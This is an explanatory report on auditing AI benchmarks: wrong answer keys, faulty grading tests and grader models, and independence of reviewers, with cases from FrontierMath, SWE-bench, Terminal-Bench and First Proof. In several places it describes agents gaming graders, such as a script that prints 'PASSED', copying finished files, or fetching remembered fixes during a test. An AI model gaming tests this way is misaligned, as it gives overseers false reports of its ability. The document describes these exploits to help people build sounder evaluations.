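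The list of changes does not explain why the earlier reviews missed so much. Bad luck with the subsample is unlikely to be the reason, because if 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of only 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about three times in 10,000. Stricter standards may explain part of the difference, since the 42% covers all the errors the update addressed, while the May notice covered only fatal ones. Epoch AI also added problems after the first announcement, and these may have been worse. If neither factor mattered much, the second reviewers overlooked almost nine errors in ten.

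That would be plausible if they mostly read solutions instead of working out their own. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The 2024 announcement describes reviewers verifying correctness but does not mention blind solving. A mathematician who follows a written solution can find each step reasonable and still miss a case that the author forgot. Software could not provide a second opinion at the time either, because the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. By 2026 models had become good enough to help reviewers find problems to recheck, namely those where several strong models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key.

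The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch AI's posts. The same happened with Humanity's Last Exam. In both cases, the original scores were more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much each model could do.

### Automated searches for wrong keys

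Blind solving by people is practical for a set of 300 items, but with hundreds of thousands, builders try to use software to choose which ones to check. In a common method called confident learning, the builder trains a model on the existing labels and applies it to items held out of its training. The method flags an item when the model gives a high probability to a label other than the recorded one.

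In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to search ten standard test sets for label errors and found that correcting the labels can change the ranking of models. The error rates they reported are minimums, since people checked only the items the method flagged.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) measured how many errors the method misses. RVL-CDIP is the usual test for software that sorts documents by type. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for them. Seven student volunteers then inspected every page over about two years. The project leader rechecked every label the volunteers had rejected or doubted, and a sample of those they had accepted.

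Volunteers found errors in about 10.5% of the page labels. On roughly half of the mislabelled pages, none of the 16 categories was right. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The volunteers saw each page's label before judging it, so they may have missed some errors, and the true rate could be higher.

The same research group had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 1,000 training pages per category. The rate for the same kinds of error in the full review of the training pages was 9.0%. Sampling can therefore come close to the true rate if reviewers are able to judge each item. This makes it more likely that FrontierMath's early estimate was wrong because of how people reviewed the problems.

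Larson and Leach used the human verdicts to test confident learning with 11 models on the 40,000 test pages. Reviewers had found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of these pages. The estimates from confident learning ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. The table also includes a simpler rule that flags every page where the model's prediction differs from the label.

| Method | Wrong labels found | Flags that were right |
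|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 10.5% to 22.8% | 39.7% to 57.1% |
| Flag every disagreement | 23.5% to 38.4% | 38.3% to 53.3% |

Confident learning assumes that label errors are rare and have no pattern, but in RVL-CDIP they are common and mostly follow the same pattern. Of the documents labelled as letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters learns to classify similar memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11 models, found the smallest share of errors.

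The flags were still useful for making corrections. When reviewers had found a better category for a flagged page, the model's prediction matched it 67% to 89% of the time. But someone who checked only the flagged pages would have thought the set was much better than it was.

Language models can check answer keys without first being trained on them. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, used three language models to judge the items in 15 Arabic evaluation sets. It removed only the items that all three flagged, which were 5.3% of the total. One key gave the number of NATO members as 15, though there are now 32. In another item, three of the options were equally plausible, but the key accepted only one.

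Requiring all three models to agree prevents many false alarms but lets more errors through. If each model flags 60% of the faulty items, and their mistakes are independent, all three will flag only about 22% of them. Deleting items automatically can also change what a set represents, for instance if the models wrongly flag questions about local customs. Using the flags to decide which items people review first is safer.

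A model's stated confidence can also help reviewers find questions with faulty wording. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such questions, models' stated confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points on average. That difference is too small to identify individual faulty questions, but a group of items with unusually low confidence may be worth checking early. Low confidence is less useful for finding wrong keys, because a model can confidently give the correct answer to a clear question and still be marked wrong.

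### Errors by the grading model

When a language model grades responses, it can mark a correct answer wrong even if the key is right. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in both the key and the grading for Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics olympiad problems. Omni-MATH's builders had trained a model, Omni-Judge, specifically to compare responses with the key.

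A mathematician read every problem twice. The team then edited 647 problems (14.6%), in some cases only to fix the formatting, and marked 247 as unsuitable for grading against a short exact answer. Of these 247, 115 asked for a proof, although the answer key contained little more than "proven", 61 had an image in the original competition, and 54 asked for an estimate that the competition would have scored by how close it was. The result is Omni-MATH-2. For 28 of the problems with images, GPT-5 correctly replied that the text did not contain enough information. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these replies wrong, and GPT-5 mini, the team's second grader, marked all 28 wrong.

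The team then had five models answer the remaining 4,181 problems, and both graders marked the responses. On GPT-5's answers, the two graders disagreed 338 times. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found that the problem or its key was at fault in 14. In the other cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it did not recognise equivalent expressions. In one case, the only difference was that one fraction had been simplified.

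Keys and graders can also both be wrong on the same problem. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 answered with a general condition that covers all such pairs. One grader, GPT-5 mini, marked this answer wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct. Another, Omni-Judge, accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

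The choice of grader changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. The graders also differed more on harder problems. On the hardest quarter, one model scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini. A weak grader can therefore make a set look harder than it is.

For the 4,181 problems, Ballon and colleagues checked only GPT-5's answers, and only where the graders disagreed. If both graders made the same mistake, nobody noticed, so the results do not show how accurate GPT-5 mini is overall. They did not check the keys systematically either, and the 14 faulty items turned up by accident. Before using a grading model, a builder should have experts mark a random sample of responses, including some on which all the graders agree, and compare the experts' marks with the model's. The builder has to repeat this check when the models under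 test improve, because their correct answers may take forms that are new to the grader.

Older or easier sets have similar problems. Ballon and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in MMLU and a 2022 analysis that found errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a set in which models choose the most likely continuation of a short text.

### Wrong keys on items that models pass

Builders often check answer keys only for the questions that a model fails. This saves time because those questions are more likely to have wrong keys, but it misses every question where the model's answer matches a wrong key.

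Suppose a set of 1,000 items has 100 wrong keys. On 20 of these items, model A gives the same wrong answer as the key and earns the point. An audit of A's failures corrects the other 80 keys but leaves these 20 unexamined. Model B is as good as A on the other 980 items, but it answers these 20 correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 sound items | 720 | 720 |
| Correct on the 80 corrected items | 60 | 60 |
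| Points on the 20 unexamined items | 20 | 0 |
| Score after the audit | 80% | 78% |
| Score with all keys correct | 78% | 80% |

The audit has moved the weaker model into first place. It checked only items where A had been marked wrong, so it could raise A's score but not lower it.

Models and question authors sometimes make the same mistake. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The listed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, and that an ampoule should be used immediately. FutureHouse also found a slide on a public website that could give the wrong impression, and noted that AI research tools often repeat the error. The question's author may have relied on the same slide.

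In RVL-CDIP, shared mistakes were far more common than in the example with models A and B. An audit of every page where a model disagreed with the label would have missed 62% to 77% of the wrong labels. Those models had trained on labels with the same errors, so the share missed may be lower for language models that have not seen a set's keys. Using several unrelated models would also reduce that share, but they would still have some misconceptions in common because they learned from the same websites and textbooks.

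The city's lawyers can catch such errors because they review a random sample of the other 276 items as well as the 24 that all four models failed. Suppose they find 9 wrong keys among the 24, and 2 in a sample of 60 from the rest. This suggests about 9 wrong keys among the 276, and so about 18 in the whole set, or 6%. The estimate is very uncertain, because 2 in a sample of 60 is compatible with anything from 2 to about 30 wrong keys among the 276. With only 300 items, the city would do better to have reviewers solve all of them blind.

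## Reviewing tasks graded by software tests

A blind solve checks a written answer key, but when a program grades the task, the program needs checking too. Suppose the city also wants the model to enter each deposit claim in the office's case database. The lawyers agree that the tenant should get back 1,140, and the model enters that amount. A script checking the database may still reject the entry because it expects "1140.00". Programming sets provide most of the evidence on such faults, because their builders reuse tests that software developers wrote for another purpose.

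### How hidden tests grade a repair

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report of a problem and the code from before the developer's fix, and has to write its own change, called a patch. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, two groups of tests that the model can't see then grade the patch:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place. They check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
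- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The patch gets the point only if it passes every test in both groups. The developers wrote the tests to check a fix they already knew, and did not have to consider what someone who had read only the report might write.

A test is too strict if it requires details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, users wanted its diagrams to show the type information in their programs. The developer's fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import a function by that name. The name isn't in the issue report, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before any tests run.

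Other tests check unstated requirements. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, says only that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The developer had fixed three separate problems at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described error but failed on the other two.

Tests can also check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache can pass without ever storing or returning anything.

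Tests lower scores when they are too strict or check unstated requirements, and raise them when they check too little. A set can have both faults, and readers can't tell from the total score how far the effects cancel out.

### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any rating was 2 or higher. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. Including a few other problems, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest, including as many long tasks as possible, and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

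One dissenting developer was enough to exclude a task, and Epoch AI later called the error rate of the remaining set relatively low. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 tasks and checked unstated requirements in 26, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

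The 2024 review probably missed these because the developers judged the tests by reading them. It is hard to notice that a test would reject an alternative solution without having one to try. Many of the developers were also new to the projects. By 2026 OpenAI had thousands of attempts by models, including correct patches that the tests had rejected.

In the 2024 review, developers also had no rating for tests that check too little and could only mention them in a free comment. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a later audit that found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks accepted wrong patches. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review patches that had passed the tests, and they would not have merged many of them. Because maintainers can reject working code for its style, this result doesn't show how many of the patches were wrong.

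### The error ceiling

The error ceiling is the highest score that honest, correct work can earn when some items are faulty. If every one of the 82 faulty tasks rejects correct work, it is

1 − 82/500 = 83.6%

The best score at the time, 80.9%, was only 2.7 points below the ceiling, a gap of 13 or 14 tasks. The other 362 tasks are unlikely to lower the ceiling much, because o3 solved them consistently, which shows that their tests accept at least some solutions.

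If a model guesses or remembers what a faulty test requires, it can exceed the ceiling, or get close to it without solving nearly all the sound tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on remembered release notes. Suppose a model scores 80.9%. If it passed no faulty tasks, it solved about 97% of the 418 sound ones. If it passed 31 faulty tasks, it solved only about 89% of the sound ones, which means it failed more than three times as many of them.

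OpenAI stopped reporting the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### How models scored 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People added written requirements to each task to avoid the faults of the earlier set. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI, whose own models compete on the set, also audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the set. In the other, five software engineers studied each task and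 formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

If all 249 broken tasks had rejected correct work, the highest possible score for correct work would have been 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 solved tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

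Part of the explanation is that some "broken" tasks have tests that check too little, and models pass those easily. The engineers gave this as the main fault for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the set. That leaves 180 tasks that might reject correct work, which raises the ceiling to 75.4%, or 551 tasks. At least 36 passes still need another explanation. A model can pass a task with a missing requirement if it guesses the requirement from the surrounding code, and some models remembered the fix or fetched it from the internet during the test. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly, since the other review found fewer faults.

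A calculation of the highest achievable score should therefore count only the tasks whose tests reject correct work. Auditors should report whether each faulty test rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work, because the share of broken tasks alone doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low.

### Faults in tasks that nobody flagged

The engineers and agents looked closely at only 286 tasks. The other 445 had passed the automatic filter, but nobody measured how many faults it had missed. If one in ten of those tasks was faulty, the engineers' estimate of the share of faulty tasks would rise from 34% to about 40%. OpenAI could have checked a random sample of the 445. If engineers had examined 60 and found nothing wrong, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 445 were faulty.

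Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, reviewed all 731 tasks for version 2. First, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. A second check ran four combinations of model and software on every task, and a language model judged whether each failure came from the solver or the task. This second check found 39 tasks that looked faulty but that the comparison had missed, because some faults show up only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Together the two checks flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. A final pass over the whole set led to changes in 340 more tasks, most of which neither check had flagged.

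| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give the solution away | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The changes affected 480 tasks, or 66%, but more than half of them concern the grading software, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. The four kinds of fault in instructions and tests account for 212 tasks, or 29%. The 66% is therefore not an error rate comparable to OpenAI's 30%. Of the 119 repaired tasks with unstated requirements, the flags had led to only 25, and the other 94 turned up in the final pass.

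The engineers never changed a test to suit the instructions, because that would have changed what the set measured. If the reference solution added a behaviour that the tests checked, the instructions had to name the behaviour but not the way to program it. For example, one task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models reported the folder name "Sample.app", while the tests required "Sample". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems tested on the new version solved the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to solve each repaired task from the new text before it could go into the set.

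At least one system has solved each of the 642 remaining tasks, so none is impossible. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on them. On the original set, no system could have come close to that score without passing broken tasks.

Audits that start from failures also tend to miss tests that are too lenient. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined answers that five evaluation sets had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, but it reports no such rate for answers marked as passes. When Zhang and colleagues fed wrong solutions to the graders of six agent benchmarks, the graders were more often too lenient than too strict. DeepSWE, a programming set with tests written specially for it, gave full marks on 36 of 106 tasks even after the researchers removed a block of changes from the reference solution. Finding lenient tests requires running them on wrong solutions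 or reviewing the answers that passed.

### Terminal-Bench

Tasks can also break after their release. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line, one early task required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May that version 2.1 would correct 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Those tasks had already received three hours of human review each on average, and the benchmark's builders had also let an AI agent try to cheat on every one. Nine of the 28 relied on something on the internet that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL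 query, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect of the same database language. Many of the corrections came from users, and the AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of them.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.958). Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath had a similar effect.

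All three kinds of correction deal with correct work that failed. Before the release, the blogger jonathanpgabor had looked for tests that would pass incorrect work. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions. The model gave 15 tasks a poor rating, and the blogger thought two of those ratings were wrong. In one of the other 13 tasks, an agent has to recover lost changes to a website from its version history. The finished files are also in a folder the agent can open, and the tests compare only file contents, so an agent could copy the files and pass without recovering anything.

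### Text-to-SQL sets

In a text-to-SQL set, each item has a question in English, a database and a reference query written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. The model's query can be written differently from the reference and still pass, but if the reference query is wrong, a correct query usually fails.

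*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random items from BIRD, one of the main sets, and found errors in 68 of them (34%). The BIRD team had published a revised version in November 2025, after a review led by five doctoral students and engineers from industry, but 47 of the 68 errors remained in it.

The researchers then automated the search. Four language models from different companies write a query for each question. If their results agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If each model were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong in only 0.35⁴ = 1.5% of cases. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so SALUS also compares the structure of the queries and runs checks such as whether a question beginning with "how many" leads to a count. It learns which model is most reliable for each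 kind of query. On 298 items with hand-checked labels, it scored 0.92 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A majority vote of the four models scored 0.89, so a builder can get most of the benefit with much less effort.

SALUS estimated error rates of about 37% and 27% for the full development sets of BIRD and Spider, an older set. Other audits of BIRD's development set have reported rates from 7% to 50%. Much of the difference comes from methods and definitions, such as whether ambiguous questions count as errors, so an error rate means little without a definition of error.

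Leading systems score over 80% on BIRD. They could do so even if 37% of the references are wrong, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance, and systems tuned on similar items may have learned the annotators' habits. Either way, the top of the ranking is unreliable, because the best systems are 1 to 3 points apart and Zhou and colleagues calculate that label errors alone make gaps of up to about 5 points uncertain.

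### Tools that audit agent tasks

Software can now search many sets for such faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 sets for problems in the instructions, software environment and grading. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. People checked 56 of these findings and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly.

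For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the researchers compared the tool's findings with the maintainers' own corrections. The tool, running an earlier Claude model, found 14 of 21 faults, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without access to OpenAI's account. With records of earlier attempts, the tool generally reported more major problems but missed some that it had found from the task alone, so it is worth running it both with and without the records.

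*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a similar tool, BenchGuard, which labels its findings as confirmed, likely or possible. These labels reflect only the model's confidence, and an expert still has to decide whether each finding is correct.

Running a solution that should exploit a suspected grader fault gives stronger evidence than a model's opinion. For Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, Zhang and colleagues had one agent look for faults in the grading programs and another try to refute each finding. Of 723 findings, 158 survived. The researchers could turn 70 of those into solutions and run them, which confirmed 36 findings and refuted 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on the researchers' computers. One confirmed fault was in a grader that compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that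 had assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".

Small scoring errors can have large effects. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found a tax test whose scorer deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. After they corrected the scorer, the acceptance rate for the same answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

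Models are not yet reliable enough to write the tests unaided. Zhang and colleagues' system generated tests for Terminal-Bench tasks, but these accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### A checklist before release

Each task should pass five checks. The last column applies them to the city's task of entering a deposit claim in the database.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | In the city's task |
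|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | Broken software, missing files, outdated links | A lawyer's correct entry earns the point |
| An empty answer fails | Tests that check nothing relevant | An untouched database earns nothing |
| A different correct solution passes | Tests that are too strict | "1140.00" counts as well as "1,140" |
| A shortcut fails | Tests that check too little | The right amount in another tenant's file earns nothing |
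| An engineer who sees only the prompt can tell what is wanted | Unstated requirements | A caseworker who has not seen the script makes the entry and passes |

The first two checks are easy to automate, but they find only gross faults. Submitting an empty answer can reveal surprising ones, though. In τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues found 23 tasks where an agent that did nothing received full marks. In these tasks, the correct outcome left the database unchanged, and the grader did not check whether the agent had given the customer the right answer.

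The different correct solution can come from patches that several models wrote and an engineer judged to be right. Wrong solutions are most useful when they are nearly right, such as the reference solution with one step missing. At least one shortcut should attack the grading itself. On the original SWE-bench Pro, an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get the point without changing the code. Version 2 prevents this by copying only the patch into a fresh environment and running the tests there.

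The fifth check adapts the blind solve from the previous section and takes the most time. The engineer should write a solution and run the tests on it, because someone who only reads the prompt may misunderstand it without noticing. The builder should also run every check three times, because two SWE-bench Verified tasks gave different results for the same patches when Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests.

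Passing all five checks shows only that a task's tests correctly grade the solutions somebody thought to try. Stronger models will write other solutions, so the builder should review a sample of both passes and failures again whenever a new model is tested.

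## Making the review independent

The lawyers have now solved the city's items blind and tested its grading script. But they all work for the city, and its housing department has already told the press that a model will answer letters next year. Even careful, competent reviewers can have a reason to find few errors, or only those that suit someone.

### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer may have ties to the person who wrote an item, the organization that owns the evaluation set, the companies whose models are tested on it, or whoever pays for the work. These ties cause different problems and need different checks.

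| Independent of | What this guards against | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The item's author | Repeating the author's mistake, or defending it | The review record: who wrote the item, who solved it, and whether the solver had seen the key |
| The set's owner | Hiding a bad result, or showing reviewers only the best items | The contract: whether reviewers may publish without approval, and who drew the sample |
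| The developers of tested models | Training on the items, or disputing only the keys that cost their own models points | A dated list of who has had access, the reviewers' employers, and each developer's scores on items it has and has not seen |
| The funder | Going easy on the set to secure the next grant | Published accounts, and whether any payment depends on the findings |

A reviewer can be independent in one respect and not in another. A law professor who checks the city's answer keys for a fee did not write them and has no link to an AI company, but the city, which owns the set, is paying her. If one of the AI companies paid her instead, she would be independent of the city but not of that company. The city's best option is probably to pay her a fixed fee in advance and give her the right to publish whatever she finds.

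### Who owns FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the arrangement. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to all the problem statements and to the solutions for all but 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else.

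Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement in stages. The contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Epoch AI then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

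Contributors, researchers and members of the public raised concerns. One obvious objection is that OpenAI could advertise its scores on a test to which it held most of the answers. Access to the problems is more valuable because a program can check the answers. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026), which introduced a different mathematics test, notes that such answers are also suitable for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers could not rule this out, because Epoch AI's clarification covers who may see the problems and not what OpenAI may do with them.

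Epoch AI replied that a set of this size needs a lot of money, that it had approached several possible funders, and that working with industry gives a benchmark more influence. It accepted that it had communicated poorly and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI now states on its funding page that most of its money comes from grants and donations, that it also has contracts with organisations that work on AI, and that it built FrontierMath in partnership with OpenAI.

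The holdout gives some protection. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions the company has than on the other 50, and rival models did not, that would be a warning sign. But with only 50 problems in the holdout, chance could produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points when scores are near 50%. OpenAI also has the statements of those 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

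Who runs the test also matters. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored over 32%, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more computing power, and that the two runs had covered different selections of problems. These are ordinary explanations, but OpenAI holds most of the answers, which gives readers a reason to prefer the lower figure.

Ownership also affects who can look for errors. A mathematician who wants to check the answer keys needs permission from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the keys are used to score. Epoch AI itself organised the 2026 review that found faults in 42% of the problems, which is a sign of its honesty. Still, the first public warning about those faults came a year and a half after the announcement.

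### Audits by companies that compete on the set

OpenAI audited two coding sets on which it competes, and Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, audited Humanity's Last Exam. Such companies have evidence that outsiders lack, because they can run their models many times on every item. The Alibaba audit used 20,000 answers from each model. A university group would struggle to pay for this, and it can't run a company's unreleased models.

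The companies also decide which sets to audit, and when. OpenAI looked into SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed. A company whose model leads a ranking has little reason to question the test, so the sets that favour the strongest companies may get the least scrutiny. If a company starts from the items its own model failed, its corrections can only raise that model's score, as in the earlier example of models A and B. When a well-known company stops reporting results on a set, others may follow, and a comparison that its rivals were winning may disappear. None of this shows that either audit was dishonest, and Zhai and colleagues' corrections did not favour the Qwen model they tested.

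Findings are more convincing when parties with opposing interests agree. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI and Scale AI found similar shares of faulty tasks, although Scale AI owns the set and would presumably have preferred a lower figure. The two teams defined faults differently, so the close match is partly luck, but OpenAI's interests alone can't easily explain the result. The team behind Humanity's Last Exam estimated a lower share of faulty questions than FutureHouse, which had no stake in the exam's reputation. Each side used the rule for flagging questions that suited its case.

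A company can make its audit easier to trust by publishing a verdict for every item, giving the owner a chance to reply, and including a random sample of items that its own models passed. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, reviewed only the SWE-bench Pro tasks that a filter had flagged.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, is designed to avoid these ties. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues took ten questions from their own unpublished research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted encrypted answers and revealed them on 13 February. The project had no funding, and none of its 11 authors worked for an AI company or advised one while it ran.

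The questions were independent of the companies, but the companies tested their own models. Anyone could try the questions and report the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company thought at least six were probably correct, and its chief scientist conceded that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had solved only two. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the difference came from better models, better software or help from human mathematicians.

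For the second round, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians from outside the organising team submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026, and recorded in advance how hard and how new they thought each proof was.
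2. Another expert checked each human proof.
3. The organisers tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs from university teams that call public models. Each ran on a fresh machine under the organisers' control, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger.
5. Two or three specialists refereed each solution. An editorial board read their reports and gave a single verdict.
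6. The organisers published the problems, solutions, referee reports, program code and logs.

The referees chose from four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. They chose minor over major revisions if they would trust a specialist to fix the error without having to review the correction themselves. This rule is useful for any set graded by people because it replaces a vague judgement about seriousness with one a referee can make.

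The referees had graded 39 solutions when the round ended on 10 June. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Two more had a solution that might be repairable with a lot of work. No system made substantial progress on one problem, in metric geometry. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

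Some ties remained because OpenAI and Anthropic had donated money. The organisers used such donations for costs that included modest research funding for the referees, but not to pay the editorial board or the foundation's directors. They also had grants from foundations. The referees didn't know which system had written a solution, so they could not easily favour a donor. The editors did know, and they gave the final verdicts, but anyone can compare those verdicts with the published reports.

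The people who set the problems had suggested the referees, and at least one of them seems to have been a referee too. Several systems had copied the argument of a paper by Richard Schwartz, who set the second problem, without properly crediting him, and one referee complained that a solution cited other papers but not "mine". This probably did little harm, as the solution still passed, but an author may be slow to accept a proof that differs from his own. Because the referees are anonymous, outsiders cannot check their other ties. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a pledge not to work for AI companies for the people who set the problems, but not for the referees.

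Strict independence also had drawbacks. The organisers tested only publicly available models, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they turned down offers to test the most advanced internal model. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests, but the results may understate what the companies can do. Timeouts spoiled parts of the Princeton team's run, and the rules did not allow a second attempt.

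The third round ended on 14 October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems, this time with negative marks to discourage wrong answers. ProofCouncil, a program by a team that includes mathematicians from Zurich and Aarhus, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. ProofCouncil solved two more than it had in June, and Astra solved two more than its predecessor had. These gains could be due to chance, because a system that solves seven of ten problems could have a true success rate anywhere between about 40% and 90%. The rounds are also not strictly comparable, because proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

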